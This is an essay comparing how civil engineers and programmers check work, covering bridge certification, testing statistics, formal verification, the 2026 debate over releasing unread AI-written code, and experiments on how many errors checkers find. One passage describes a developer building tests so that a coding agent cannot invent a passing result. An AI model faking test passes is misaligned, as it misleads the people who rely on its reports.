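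The computer scientist Michael Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, separates normal design, where engineers vary an arrangement they know works, from radical design, where they don't yet have one. A motorway overpass is normal design, and so is another online shop. Tacoma Narrows was closer to radical design, and Jackson lists it with the space shuttle Challenger and the Comet airliner as evidence that the record of the older branches of engineering is "far from perfect". Novelty therefore doesn't cleanly separate software from structures. UK highway engineers already put novel designs in category 3, and software teams could likewise ask for a more independent check when they do something few people have done before.

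### Testing and proof

The difference that most favours software is that it is easier to test repeatedly. Reeves thought programmers relied on testing because building a program and trying it is cheaper than any other way of validating the design. Fox's firm, by contrast, had to pay heavily for every wind-tunnel test. Wayne reports that many traditional engineers would love to have automated testing, and he heard plenty of stories about critical engineering records kept in outdated spreadsheets. Mat thought software had far more checks and balances than his old field, and he was sometimes surprised that skyscrapers stayed up.

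Suppose each test picks a typical order at random and the program fails on a share p of such orders. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 3/p. So if three million test orders all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about one typical order in a million.

That is enough for a shop, but the failure target for the most critical aircraft systems is one in a billion per hour. Showing by the same reasoning that a system meets it would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Trying every input is also impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 585 years. The shop's result also holds only if real orders resemble the test orders, and an attacker's orders won't.

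Formal verification avoids the sampling problem. Someone states in a precise logical language what the program must do, then proves that the code does it for every input the statement covers. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. It never accepts a step just because the step looks plausible, so it avoids the trap that Fox described.

For a long time, proving ordinary software correct took too much work to be practical. The best-known example of the work involved is seL4, a small kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which decides which programs may use which parts of the machine. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years, or about 2.3 for every thousand lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years. Reeves wrote in 1992 that formal proofs had never been of much practical interest to the industry.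 He thought programmers would go on building and testing even if proof became as automatic as compiling.

AI has now sharply reduced the work of formally verifying software. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did this with a partner, Theorem. A computer can check the proofs. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

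Each proof covers only the properties and conditions in its statement. For a library used with RISC-V processors, a family of computer chips, the proof establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program that satisfies it could still return the wrong answer. The original seL4 proof was much stronger, showing that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires, but it assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly.

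A proof also can't show that the specification is what people wanted. If the shop's specification compares the £50 limit with the price before the discount, and the managers meant the price after it, a program with a flawless proof will charge the wrong customers. The bridge engineer's equivalent is a wrong load in the approval in principle. *From Bridges and Rockets, Lessons for Software Systems*, by the NASA researcher Michael Holloway, concludes from cases including Tacoma Narrows that software makers should not rely on a single method of verification. Moisseiff had an excellent theory, but a wind tunnel test of a model might have shown him what it left out.

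### The argument from trust

Some people think that programs don't need so much checking, since everyone already relies on expert work that they haven't examined. They borrow a comparison that Richard Gisselquist (1998), in *Engineering in software*, made for a different purpose. People cross a bridge without measuring its beams or repeating the stress analysis, Gisselquist wrote, and they use a compiler without verifying its algorithms. As an argument for using unread code, it runs like this:

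1. People reasonably cross bridges without repeating the stress analysis.
2. Programs are like bridges in this respect, because experts make them for people who lack the expertise to judge them.
3. So people may reasonably use code that nobody has read.

Gisselquist's conclusion was nearly the opposite: the cost of failure makes engineering principles a requirement in both fields.

The first premise is true because other people checked the bridge before the driver arrived. For a category 3 bridge, a second firm had done its own analysis of the structure, and the authority could have kept the bridge closed. The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion, that people may use code they haven't read if somebody competent has checked it and could have stopped its release. They don't support using code that nobody has checked.

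The argument also shifts from the customer's position to the developer's. A customer of the online shop is like a driver and can't be expected to read anything. A developer who releases a program is like the design firm, which couldn't answer the highway authority by pointing out that drivers don't check bridges.

A defender of the argument could reply that drivers have never heard of CG 300 and trust bridges because bridges hardly ever fall down, so people could also trust code once it has a good record. A long record is evidence, and for a program that can do little harm it may be enough. But a record is a guide only to things that people make and use in the same way. If a country abolished its bridge checks, the safety of its old bridges would be a poor guide to the safety of its new ones. New versions of coding agents appear every few months, so each has only a short record.

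Unread work can be trustworthy if somebody has checked the process that produced it. American house builders rely on joist tables for this reason, as programmers do on compilers. Defenders of unread AI code rely heavily on the compiler example.

### The debate over unread code in 2026

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to value readable code, announced on X on 23 July 2026 that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents". Reading it would have lost him the speed that the agents gave him. Instead, he surrounded them with constraints, including several kinds of automated testing and measures of code quality. One was mutation testing, in which a tool puts small faults into a program to see whether the tests catch them. He was confident in the code because it had passed all of these, according to the post as Seemann quotes it.

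Martin also compared the code with a compiler's output. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), an article on a software company's blog, quotes him as saying that he doesn't review the code for the same reason he doesn't review the binary, the machine instructions a compiler produces. He trusted a "properly constrained" AI, but only "within limits".

Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, also expects people to stop reading most code line by line, but he rejects the equivalence. He argues that nobody can certify an agent as people certified older code generators, because an agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) also names this variability as one reason programmers distrust AI-written code.

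Variability in an agent's output matters most to someone who wants to check the agent once and then trust everything it produces. It matters less for any single program, because the code doesn't change once written and people can test it like any other code. A bigger difference between agents and compilers is how precise their instructions are. Source code fixes what the compiled program must do, so a compiler is either right or wrong. "Free delivery on orders over £50" doesn't specify whether the limit applies before or after a discount, so an agent must guess unless someone tells it. Developers don't trust even compilers completely. For level A aircraft software, they have to examine the compiled program wherever the compiler has added code that they can't trace to the source.

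Bobby Goldsmith (2026) reports in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* that by 19 August Martin "barely" looked at the code, though he was still working hard to control his agents. Martin ran the program, had one agent diagnose the problems and another fix them, and then used agents to audit and repair the fixes. In September he wrote that he no longer needed his harness, the system of constraints around the agents, because they had improved so much while he was building it. The post, which Fowler (2026) quotes in *Fragments* for 16 September, suggests that almost nobody may need more than a very loose harness.

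Seemann describes this as walking back. Martin was retreating from the constraints, and nothing in the quoted post suggests that he had gone back to reading code. In July he had said he was confident because the code had passed all of his tests, and the retreat removes much of that reason. If most of the tests go, his confidence rests on his experience of the agents.

Other developers have kept the constraints. Frédéric Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, bases his confidence on a written specification and on tests that the agent derives from it before writing any code. The agent then turns these tests into a script that queries the finished program without using the AI, so the AI can't invent a pass. Bouchery accepts that a verdict is only as good as its test. He compares the agent to a competent subcontractor who doesn't know the business and fills gaps in the specification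 by guessing. Michael Hilton (2026), in *From Stonemasons to Carpenters*, draws on his grandfather's work building concrete bridges in California. He compares developers to the carpenters who made the wooden moulds for the concrete, because developers now make the tests, documents and other limits that shape the code an AI produces.

Both comparisons change the answer to Reeves. If the specification is now the design and the agent is a subcontractor, software does have a construction stage, and an agent that guesses is the kind of builder site inspectors exist to catch. Bouchery's tests do part of an inspector's job. But when one agent derives the tests from the specification and also writes the code, the same misreading of the specification can end up in both, much as a bridge's designer and checker can start from the same wrong load. Having a second agent audit the first helps only to the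 extent that the second makes different mistakes.

Tests also leave out cases that nobody thought of. Wayne's *Uncle Bob and Silver Bullets*, written years before this debate, criticised Martin for relying on unit tests, which try small pieces of a program separately, and for dismissing formal methods and other ways of finding errors. Martin's July list included much more than unit tests, but it didn't include proof.

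Seemann first responded to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then reflected that reading had never been foolproof, since programmers overlook errors in code they have examined carefully, and the most common mistake in testing is failing to write a needed test. He sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by AI, which would only have to be better than the human one. He doesn't claim that it already is, and surveys and project records are better evidence of whether it is than anyone's principles. Charity Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, also thinks that sceptics underestimate how fast the tools improve, but she denies telling anyone to drop code review and release unread code now.

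Reducing errors would not settle who is responsible for those that remain. Seemann imagines a programmer telling a judge that the AI wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the programmer approved the release. A court can't imprison a language model. Seemann expects companies to take the risk anyway, and compares them to users of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which Denmark approved in June 2026 on condition that the driver stays responsible.

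Legal responsibility doesn't guarantee careful work. In *What engineering can teach (and learn from) us*, Wayne reports that many of his 17 interviewees felt they cared less about their software than about the physical things they had made, even when they tried to care as much. They found it easier to blame a bug on computers being bad than to admit their own mistake. Osmani wants a person to take responsibility for the decision to release each change, even when nobody has read every line. The people who sign a bridge certificate also take responsibility for their decision, but they sign after their firm has done the analysis. A developer who approves unread code after a few tests accepts similar responsibility while knowing much less about the work.

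## Experiments on how many errors a checker finds

Bridge engineers and programmers both rely on a second person to find mistakes in their work. How many mistakes remain depends on the share each check finds and on whether the checks tend to miss the same ones. Researchers in both fields have run mostly small experiments on this since the 1970s.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

Suppose two people check a set of calculations, and each finds 70% of the errors. If they are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the second misses 30% of the errors the first missed. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, of the errors.

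Now suppose that the same 20% of errors are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because both took the same wrong load from the approval in principle, and that each independently finds 87.5% of the rest. Each still finds 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of all errors, so testing the checkers one at a time would show no difference. But together they now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125, or about 21%. A third checker with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 20%, whereas a third independent checker would lower the 9% missed by two independent checkers to under 3%.

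Something similar happens whenever some errors are harder to find than others. Let m be the chance that a checker misses a particular error. Two similar checkers working apart both miss it with probability m², so the share of all errors that gets past both is the average of m²:

average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m.

In the example, the average of m is 0.3, and its square is 9%. The variance, which measures how much m differs from one error to another, is 0.1225, and adding it to the 9% gives 21%. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published this argument in 1985 for separately written programs. Two people who work separately can still miss the same errors, because those errors are hard for both of them. Two checks that work in different ways can do better, since an error that is hard to find by reading may be easy to find by testing.

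### Planted errors in structural calculations

Researchers can't put up several hundred buildings with and without design checks and count the collapses, so Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, collected data on three kinds of check. In self-checking, designers go over their own work. In independent detailed checking, another engineer goes through the calculations. In overview checking, an engineer looks for anything unreasonable in the design as a whole.

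Stewart and Melchers studied self-checking by reassessing the examination answers of engineering undergraduates, and the other two kinds of checking by surveying practising engineers. In the survey on detailed checking, they gave the engineers wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame in which they had planted several errors. They then compared the engineers' success at finding the errors with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking.

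Earlier researchers had mostly assumed a formula for error detection. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder's review of the field, *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (2023), describes one by Kupfer and Rackwitz that relates detection exponentially to checking time. Under such a formula, a checker who finds half the errors in one hour will have found 75% after two hours and 87.5% after three. This assumes that the last errors are no harder to find than the first. Stewart and Melchers concluded that the published formulas were too simple for their results, and proposed others that take account of the size of the error and the checker's time and experience. In *Checking Models in Structural Design* they called their data limited and their results preliminary.

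They also simulated an engineer sizing a rafter for a steel portal frame, the kind that holds up many warehouses. The simulation included random mistakes at realistic rates, and simulated checks then removed some of them. Checks with an efficiency (their term for the detection rate) between 0.6 and 0.9 improved the rafter's safety most, and two checks were often enough to nearly eliminate failures caused by design errors.

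This is plausible, since two fully independent checks let through 16% of errors if each catches 60%, and 1% if each catches 90%. But a simulation can't establish that real checkers catch 60%, or that a second checker catches as large a share of the remaining errors as the first caught of all of them. If both checkers tend to miss the same errors, two checks may let through many more than these figures suggest.

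The best number of checks also depends on what they cost. According to the decision model in *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989), the best strategy for a portal frame rafter is thorough self-checking plus an overview check, and one independent check should be added only if a failure would be catastrophic. CG 300 is stricter because it requires a second engineer even for the smallest structures.

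### Errors that look reasonable

In *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, Stewart (1992) had a computer repeatedly design the same concrete floor beam in 11 steps. Most of the error rates used in the simulation came from tests in which Melchers had given small design tasks to students, 423 of them according to Ren and colleagues. The students got about 1.3% of one-step calculations wrong by more than a rounding error, and misread about the same share of values in a table. The error rate for calculations grew in proportion to the number of steps, so a six-step calculation went wrong 7.7% of the time.

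The simulated designer went back over the work whenever a result looked unreasonable, for example when the beam came out more than 50% deeper or shallower than it should have been. This check removed very different shares of different errors:

| Kind of step | Errors per 1,000 designs before the self-check | Errors after it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
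| Reading a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a list | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

A slip in a calculation can put the answer out by a factor of ten, which a designer will notice. Someone who misreads a table often takes a neighbouring value, which looks reasonable. The first check looked only for unreasonable results and found 73% of the errors. A second check of the same kind would find hardly any of the 76 that remained.

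The self-check raised the share of designs without errors from 86% to 93%. A correctly designed 10-metre beam had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of failing, compared with about 1 in 22 for a beam with a single error. The average chance of failure across all designs was about five times that of a correct design, and the 7% of designs with errors accounted for about four-fifths of that average. Some errors did no harm because they made the beam stronger.

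The students' error rates are measurements, but the removal rates in the table follow from the limits Stewart chose for when a result looks unreasonable. There is better evidence for how designers make errors than for how they catch them. In *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks*, Melchers compared simulated results for a whole design task with survey results and found reasonable agreement.

A later simulation at Delft took its error rates from a different source, a general method for predicting human error, and halved them to suit design work (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014, *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*). It simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. With no check, 78% of the designs had the right amount of steel in the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and a further check by a superior raised it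 to 89%.

By this count the superior corrected only about a quarter of the designs that were still wrong. But the estimated chance of failure fell by 70% to 80%, because the superior caught nearly all the errors that left the beam badly short of steel. A check that misses most errors can still make a design much safer if it catches the worst ones.

This result also depends on the assumption that the simulated superior, like Stewart's designer, reacts only to results outside set limits, and so finds mainly large errors. De Haan and colleagues warn that their figures are useful only for comparison with each other. Even these comparisons vary, with the superior's check reducing the beam's probability of failure by a factor of about three to five in the 2014 figures, but 2.4 to 4.0 in de Haan (2012), *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering*.

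Stewart (1993), in *Structural Reliability and Error Control in Reinforced-Concrete Design and Construction*, extended the beam simulation to include construction. Design checking restored much of the safety lost to errors, but construction errors were more harmful than design errors and harder to detect and correct.

Construction still has no database of human errors like the nuclear industry's. Ren, Nane and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors*, therefore asked 14 experts in the Dutch construction industry to estimate how likely errors were under various working conditions. The researchers also asked ten questions whose answers they already knew, so that they could give more weight to the experts who did well. This method collects opinions carefully but does not measure how engineers perform.

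### Engineers who did not know about the mistake

In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Savoie and Frey (2012, *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*) observed engineers using a model to improve a system's performance. They did not tell the engineers that the model contained a planted mistake. One group of 27 changed one variable at a time, and another group of 27 changed several at once, following a statistical plan that gets more information from fewer trials.

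In the debriefing, 14 of the engineers who had changed one variable at a time identified the mistake on their own, compared with only one of the others. Knowledge of the subject helped, but the method of working made a bigger difference. Savoie and Frey attribute this to predictability: an engineer who changes one thing can roughly predict the result and will be surprised if it differs, whereas the combined effect of several changes is too hard to predict. The same reasoning suggests that programmers should review small changes one at a time, though the experiment did not test that.

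### Reading programs and testing them

Software researchers can plant errors in a program, or count real ones as they turn up, at much lower cost. The best-known early figures come from IBM, where Fagan introduced the formal code inspection in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A team of about four people, each with a set role, first studies the material. One member then explains it to the others piece by piece, covering every branch of the program, while the team looks for errors and a moderator records them. The team doesn't try to fix the errors during the meeting. Fagan advised limiting sessions to two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that.

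In 1975 the American insurer Aetna tried inspections on a business program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Programmers found 8 more per thousand in their own tests, and the acceptance test and six months of use revealed none. Fagan therefore put the detection rate at 38 out of 46, or 82%. The 46 includes only errors that were eventually found, so the true rate may have been lower. Aetna also had no second team write the program without inspections for comparison.

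In a separate IBM study of part of an operating system, inspected code had 38% fewer errors during later testing than code checked in a walk-through, a less formal group reading. Fagan cautioned that IBM's results depended on many factors and could not represent every situation.

About half the errors that Aetna's inspections found were logic errors, and in most of these something was missing rather than wrong. Fox feared that bridge checkers would never look for such omissions. Fagan gave inspectors checklists that directed them to omissions, with questions such as whether every constant was defined.

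Victor Basili and Richard Selby published a more controlled comparison in 1987. Thirty-two professional programmers and 42 students looked for known faults in programs of a few hundred lines. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program: reading the code, testing the program against its specification without seeing the code, and writing tests to run every statement. On average they found roughly half the faults. The professionals found the most by reading and the fewest by trying to run every statement. The students did not clearly find more by reading than by testing against the specification.

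Reading found more faults in the connections between parts of a program, while testing against the specification found more in the order in which a program does things. A team that uses both methods should therefore miss fewer faults than one that reads the same code twice. Most participants wrongly thought that testing had worked better than reading.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Programmers can copy the strong form of a bridge check by having several people write the same program separately and comparing the results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted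 it. They ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on less than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but they did so 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake in the geometry, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same awkward inputs. Programs from different universities also failed together, so putting the programmers in separate organisations did not make the failures independent.

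Extra versions still made failures much rarer. Knight and Leveson calculated that a group of three programs voting on each answer would fail, on average, about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

The programmers were students, and professionals might share fewer mistakes. But Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to anyone who finds the same inputs difficult, including the two firms that analyse a category 3 bridge. The bridge engineers have an advantage over the voting programs because they can discuss the reasons for any difference in their results.

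### Checkers who work together

In many industries two people make the same check side by side. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route in a railway control simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine information. In a bridge check, comparing a drawing with the calculations is mostly matching, while checking whether the calculations include every load is analysis. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

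The experiment compared two ways of using a pair, so it can't show that a pair does better than one person. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a guide by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes an earlier review by McMullan's group that covered nine studies outside healthcare. The review found no evidence that two people detect more errors than one, though most of the studies were small and used students.

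Human Reliability also describes a study in which Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines in a hospital. The nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the medicines got a truly independent one. The required checks had no significant link with fewer errors. In a "primed" check, as in ordinary code review, the first person tells the second what to expect, for example by asking a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds five milligrams of morphine.

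### People and AI models as code reviewers

A reviewer who starts from an AI model's comments is also primed. In an experiment presented in 2025, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experienced programmers review programs containing planted problems, sometimes starting from an automatically generated review. The reviewers agreed with most of the AI's comments and concentrated on the lines those comments covered. With the AI's review, they found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

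AI models have improved a great deal since that experiment, so a current one should point out more of the serious problems. But a reviewer who looks only at the places the AI flags will still miss problems elsewhere, so the two together will find hardly more than the AI alone.

Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. Contractors had inserted some of the bugs on purpose. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but a person working with it raised fewer of these false alarms and caught about as many bugs as the model alone.

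Knight and Leveson's question arises again when one AI model reviews code that another wrote. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The 60% may not apply to code review, where a model has to notice a fault rather than choose an answer. But it is a reason to measure how often a reviewing model misses the writing model's mistakes, rather than assume that a model from another company is independent.

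The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis doubts that people are well placed to catch those mistakes. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), he argues that human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, and that an experienced reviewer may notice most of them by thinking differently. A language model produces whatever is most likely to come next, so even its faulty code looks plausible. If Spinellis is right, these faults resemble the table errors in Stewart's simulation, which survived because nothing about them looked odd. His argument rests on psychological research into overconfidence and trust in automation. A direct test would have to give reviewers human and AI code with comparable faults.

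### Comparing the two sets of experiments

Neither field has tested its whole procedure. Structural researchers measured how often people make errors in small tasks, used planted errors to survey some engineers, and simulated the rest. Software researchers watched more people search real programs for faults, but most of the programs were short. No experiment here covers two firms working through CG 300 from the approval in principle to the certificates, or a software team combining review, automated tests and a staged rollout.

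Planted errors may also make checkers look better than they are. Participants in a study of error detection expect to find errors, and people miss more when they expect few. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An engineer who checks mostly sound designs is closer to the second situation, and so is a reviewer who reads changes that have already passed their tests. Savoie and Frey avoided the problem by not mentioning the mistake, and about half of their more successful group still missed it.

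Even if checkers in both fields found the same share of errors, different numbers would remain. Stewart's self-check removed 73% of the errors and left about one for every 13 beams. Aetna's inspections removed 82% and left about 36 errors in a program that took 46.5 programmer-days to write. Aetna's programmers could find the rest by running the program, whereas a beam designer would have to rely on the safety factor.

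## Records and surveys of checking in real projects

The experiments measured how people performed on small tasks set by researchers. Records of real projects cover the whole job, including its deadlines and fees, but they don't show how many errors a design started with, because nobody plants errors in a real bridge. Failure records list errors that got past every check, and review records list the problems a checker raised. Calculating a detection rate requires both kinds of record for the same projects, and hardly anyone has collected them.

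### Eight hundred failures

In the mid-1970s Matousek and Schneider, two engineers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, studied about 800 failures of buildings and other structures, using cases from insurance companies. In *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), they traced 37% of the errors to planning and design, 35% to construction and 5% to the use of the finished structure.

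They also judged whether anyone could have caught each error in time. They thought that in about a third of the cases, the next person to handle the documents could have found the error by reading them carefully. Additional checks would have found it in a little more than half. Checking would not have prevented the remaining cases, roughly one in eight. *Lessons From European Failures* (Hauser, 1979) reviewed the survey to show the bodies that write building codes where their effort would most improve safety.

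These shares are not detection rates, because the 800 cases include only errors that escaped whatever checks the projects had and did enough damage to reach an insurer. Matousek and Schneider also knew what had gone wrong in each case, while a checker has the much harder job of looking for errors without knowing where they are or whether there are any.

The split between design and construction errors also depends heavily on who collects the cases. In *Design of Safe Timber Structures*, Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) compared the Swiss survey with eight others. The share of errors traced to design ranged from 19% to 55%, and the share traced to construction from 22% to 53%. In their own set of timber failures, about half were the designer's fault, about a quarter were the fault of people on the building site, and only about 11% were due to poor wood or faulty manufacture.

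### Newspapers, arbitrators and confidential reports

*Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, compares three Dutch collections of failure cases and shows how much the source matters. The collections are cases from the building newspaper *Cobouw*, awards by arbitrators in construction disputes, and reports to a confidential scheme called ABC registration.

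| | Newspaper | Arbitration | Confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 151 | 189 |
| Main cause in design | 15% | 26% | 61% |
| Main cause in construction | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Discovered during design | Hardly any | Hardly any | 27% |
| Discovered during construction | 21% | 25% | 50% |
| Structure damaged | Over 90% | Over 90% | About 16% |

Design errors are much more common in the confidential reports, which mostly describe errors caught in time, than in the newspaper cases, which mostly describe errors that were not. Checks may work better on designs than on building work, as Stewart's simulations of a concrete beam suggested, but the difference could also come from who reported the errors. Building control officers and structural engineers, who spend much of their time reading designs, sent in over 80% of the confidential reports. Journalists often write within days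 of a collapse, when a construction error is easier to identify than a design error that takes months to establish.

Terwel and colleagues attribute about 90% of the failures to human error, and almost none simply to weak material or a heavy load within the range safety factors allow for. Among the design errors in the newspaper cases, 57% were wrong models or calculations, which a fresh calculation by a second firm might have exposed. In another 19%, a drawing or calculation did not exist, and anyone who had asked for it would have found the error without doing any analysis.

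Only about 15% of the newspaper cases involved an unusual design. This doesn't count against CG 300's rule that novel designs need a more independent check, because nobody knows what share of all Dutch structures are unusual. If the share is 2%, unusual designs fail far more often than ordinary ones. The figure does show that most failures happen to ordinary structures, which get the lighter checks.

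In at least 168 of the 401 newspaper cases, the structure had shown physical signs such as cracks before it failed completely. At a block of flats in Maastricht, workers noticed cracks in the lowest balcony slab during construction, and somebody added a steel support. Five balconies fell in 2003, a few months after the building was finished, killing two people. A criminal court fined the engineer responsible for the design €22,500, partly because nobody had investigated further after the cracks appeared. However, concrete often cracks in normal use, so a crack is not always a warning.

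Few people die as a result of these errors. The newspaper recorded 43 deaths from structural failures in 17 years, 38 of them during construction or rebuilding. Three of the dead were residents, a yearly risk of about 1 in 90 million for each person in the Netherlands. Terwel and colleagues attribute this partly to real structures usually being stronger than the calculations suggest, and partly to warnings that gave people time to get out. After cracks appeared in a concrete deck at a shopping and office complex in Amsterdam, the occupants left before anything fell, and investigators found serious flaws in the structure. The safety of Dutch homes therefore can't be credited entirely to checking.

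### Reporting errors before anything falls

ABC registration copied the main idea of CROSS, a British scheme that began in 2005. Engineers, builders and officials send CROSS confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. Specialists remove the names, add comments and publish the lessons. CROSS now covers fire safety as well. The Building Safety Act 2022 added a legal duty to report certain dangerous faults in higher-risk buildings to the regulator.

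Confidential schemes collect errors that no insurer or newspaper would hear about, but they can't show how common those errors are. Dutch building has an estimated 20,000 mistakes a year. ABC registration, a Dutch scheme, collected 189 reports in about four years, or roughly one for every 400 estimated mistakes. It published its last report in July 2011.

Brosnan (2008), a structural engineer, wanted American construction to have a reporting system like aviation's, which then received 50,000 reports a year. Aviation's system protects people from punishment for unintentional errors they report themselves, provided they haven't caused an accident or broken the law. In *Human Error and Structural Engineering*, he also thinks that reviewers who concentrate on calculations can fail to notice whether the design makes sense, much as a proofreader looking for misspellings can lose track of a novel's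 plot. He recommends going through the documents twice, once to check the numbers and once to check the design as a whole.

### How often bridges collapse

*Bridge Failure*, a page by the United Nations office for disaster risk (UNDRR), gives a 2014 estimate that 87 to 222 bridges collapse in the United States each year, with 128 as the expected number. The estimate is extrapolated from the records of some states. It is close to Fox's 1985 guess of perhaps 100 a year.

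The United States has about 624,000 bridges longer than 20 feet on public roads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highway Bridges*. About 42,000 of them were in poor condition in June 2025. At 128 collapses a year, an average bridge has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of collapsing in any given year, or about 1.5% over a 75-year life.

The statistical work behind the estimate found no period of construction whose bridges were clearly more likely to fail than others. Changes in design rules and maintenance requirements did not appear to have reduced the failure rate much either. These results are weak evidence about whether decades of stricter checking worked, because most American bridge collapses are not caused by calculation errors. Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono studied 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. About half resulted from floods and scour, in which moving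 water washes the soil away from the foundations. Ships and lorries hit others. Only about 3% were due to errors in design or construction. If the same share holds today, about four bridges a year collapse because of errors that a check of the design or building work is meant to catch, so better checking could hardly change the national total.

### Why collapses can't be set against software defects

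A software bug is like a building mistake, such as a missing reinforcing bar, in that it may never cause a failure. A bridge collapse would be more like a long failure of a bank's payment system. People who want to show that software is worse made than bridges often compare the few bridges that fall with the thousands of bugs in a large program, which means they are comparing failures with mistakes. The Dutch make perhaps 20,000 building mistakes a year, and the newspaper recorded about 24 structural incidents a year, roughly one for every 850 mistakes.

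Even if someone matched the events properly, the rates would have different units. Engineers count collapses per bridge per year, while programmers usually count defects per thousand lines of code, as at Aetna, or failures per release. A thousand lines might be a small tool or a tiny part of an operating system, and there is no natural way to convert either into an equivalent number of bridges.

Software's defect figures look worse than civil engineering's partly because more of its defects come to light. Millions of people run a popular program in different conditions, and many report its faults to the maker. A beam that is too weak may never show it, in which case its defect is never counted.

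The cost of correcting mistakes may be a fairer measure, since both fields pay it. By one estimate, failures in Dutch building cost 7.7% of turnover in 2001 and 11.4% in 2008. Software companies also spend a good deal of time repairing defects, but they rarely separate this from time spent improving the product, so the comparison remains rough.

### What code reviewers write about

Checking is easier to study in software than in civil engineering. Software review tools store each proposed change, the reviewers' comments and the final decision, whereas the discussions between a bridge's designer and its checker seldom leave the two firms. Researchers began to study the software records on a large scale in the 2010s.

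In an influential 2013 study of code review at Microsoft, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird observed and interviewed developers, surveyed managers and programmers, and classified 570 review comments. Most participants said the main reason for review was to find defects, but only a small minority of the comments were about defects, and most of those dealt with small logical slips. Comments on improving the code, for example by making it easier to read, were about twice as common. In 2015, Jacek Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported that only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

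Moritz Beller and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in two open-source projects. They classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during reviews. About three-quarters made the code easier to maintain, and a quarter corrected what the program did.

These proportions don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. Automated tests usually run before review, so there may be few defects left to comment on. Comments on readability are also useful in a program that will soon be changed. Still, code reviewers spend their time differently from bridge checkers. A category 3 checker certifies that the structure is strong enough, and does not normally comment on the elegance of the drawings.

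Google introduced code review to make developers write code that others could understand, according to one early employee. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues (2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines and got through review in under four hours, and more than three-quarters of changes had only one reviewer. A reviewer can read such small changes carefully, but four hours, most of them spent waiting, leave no time for a second person to redo the work from scratch.

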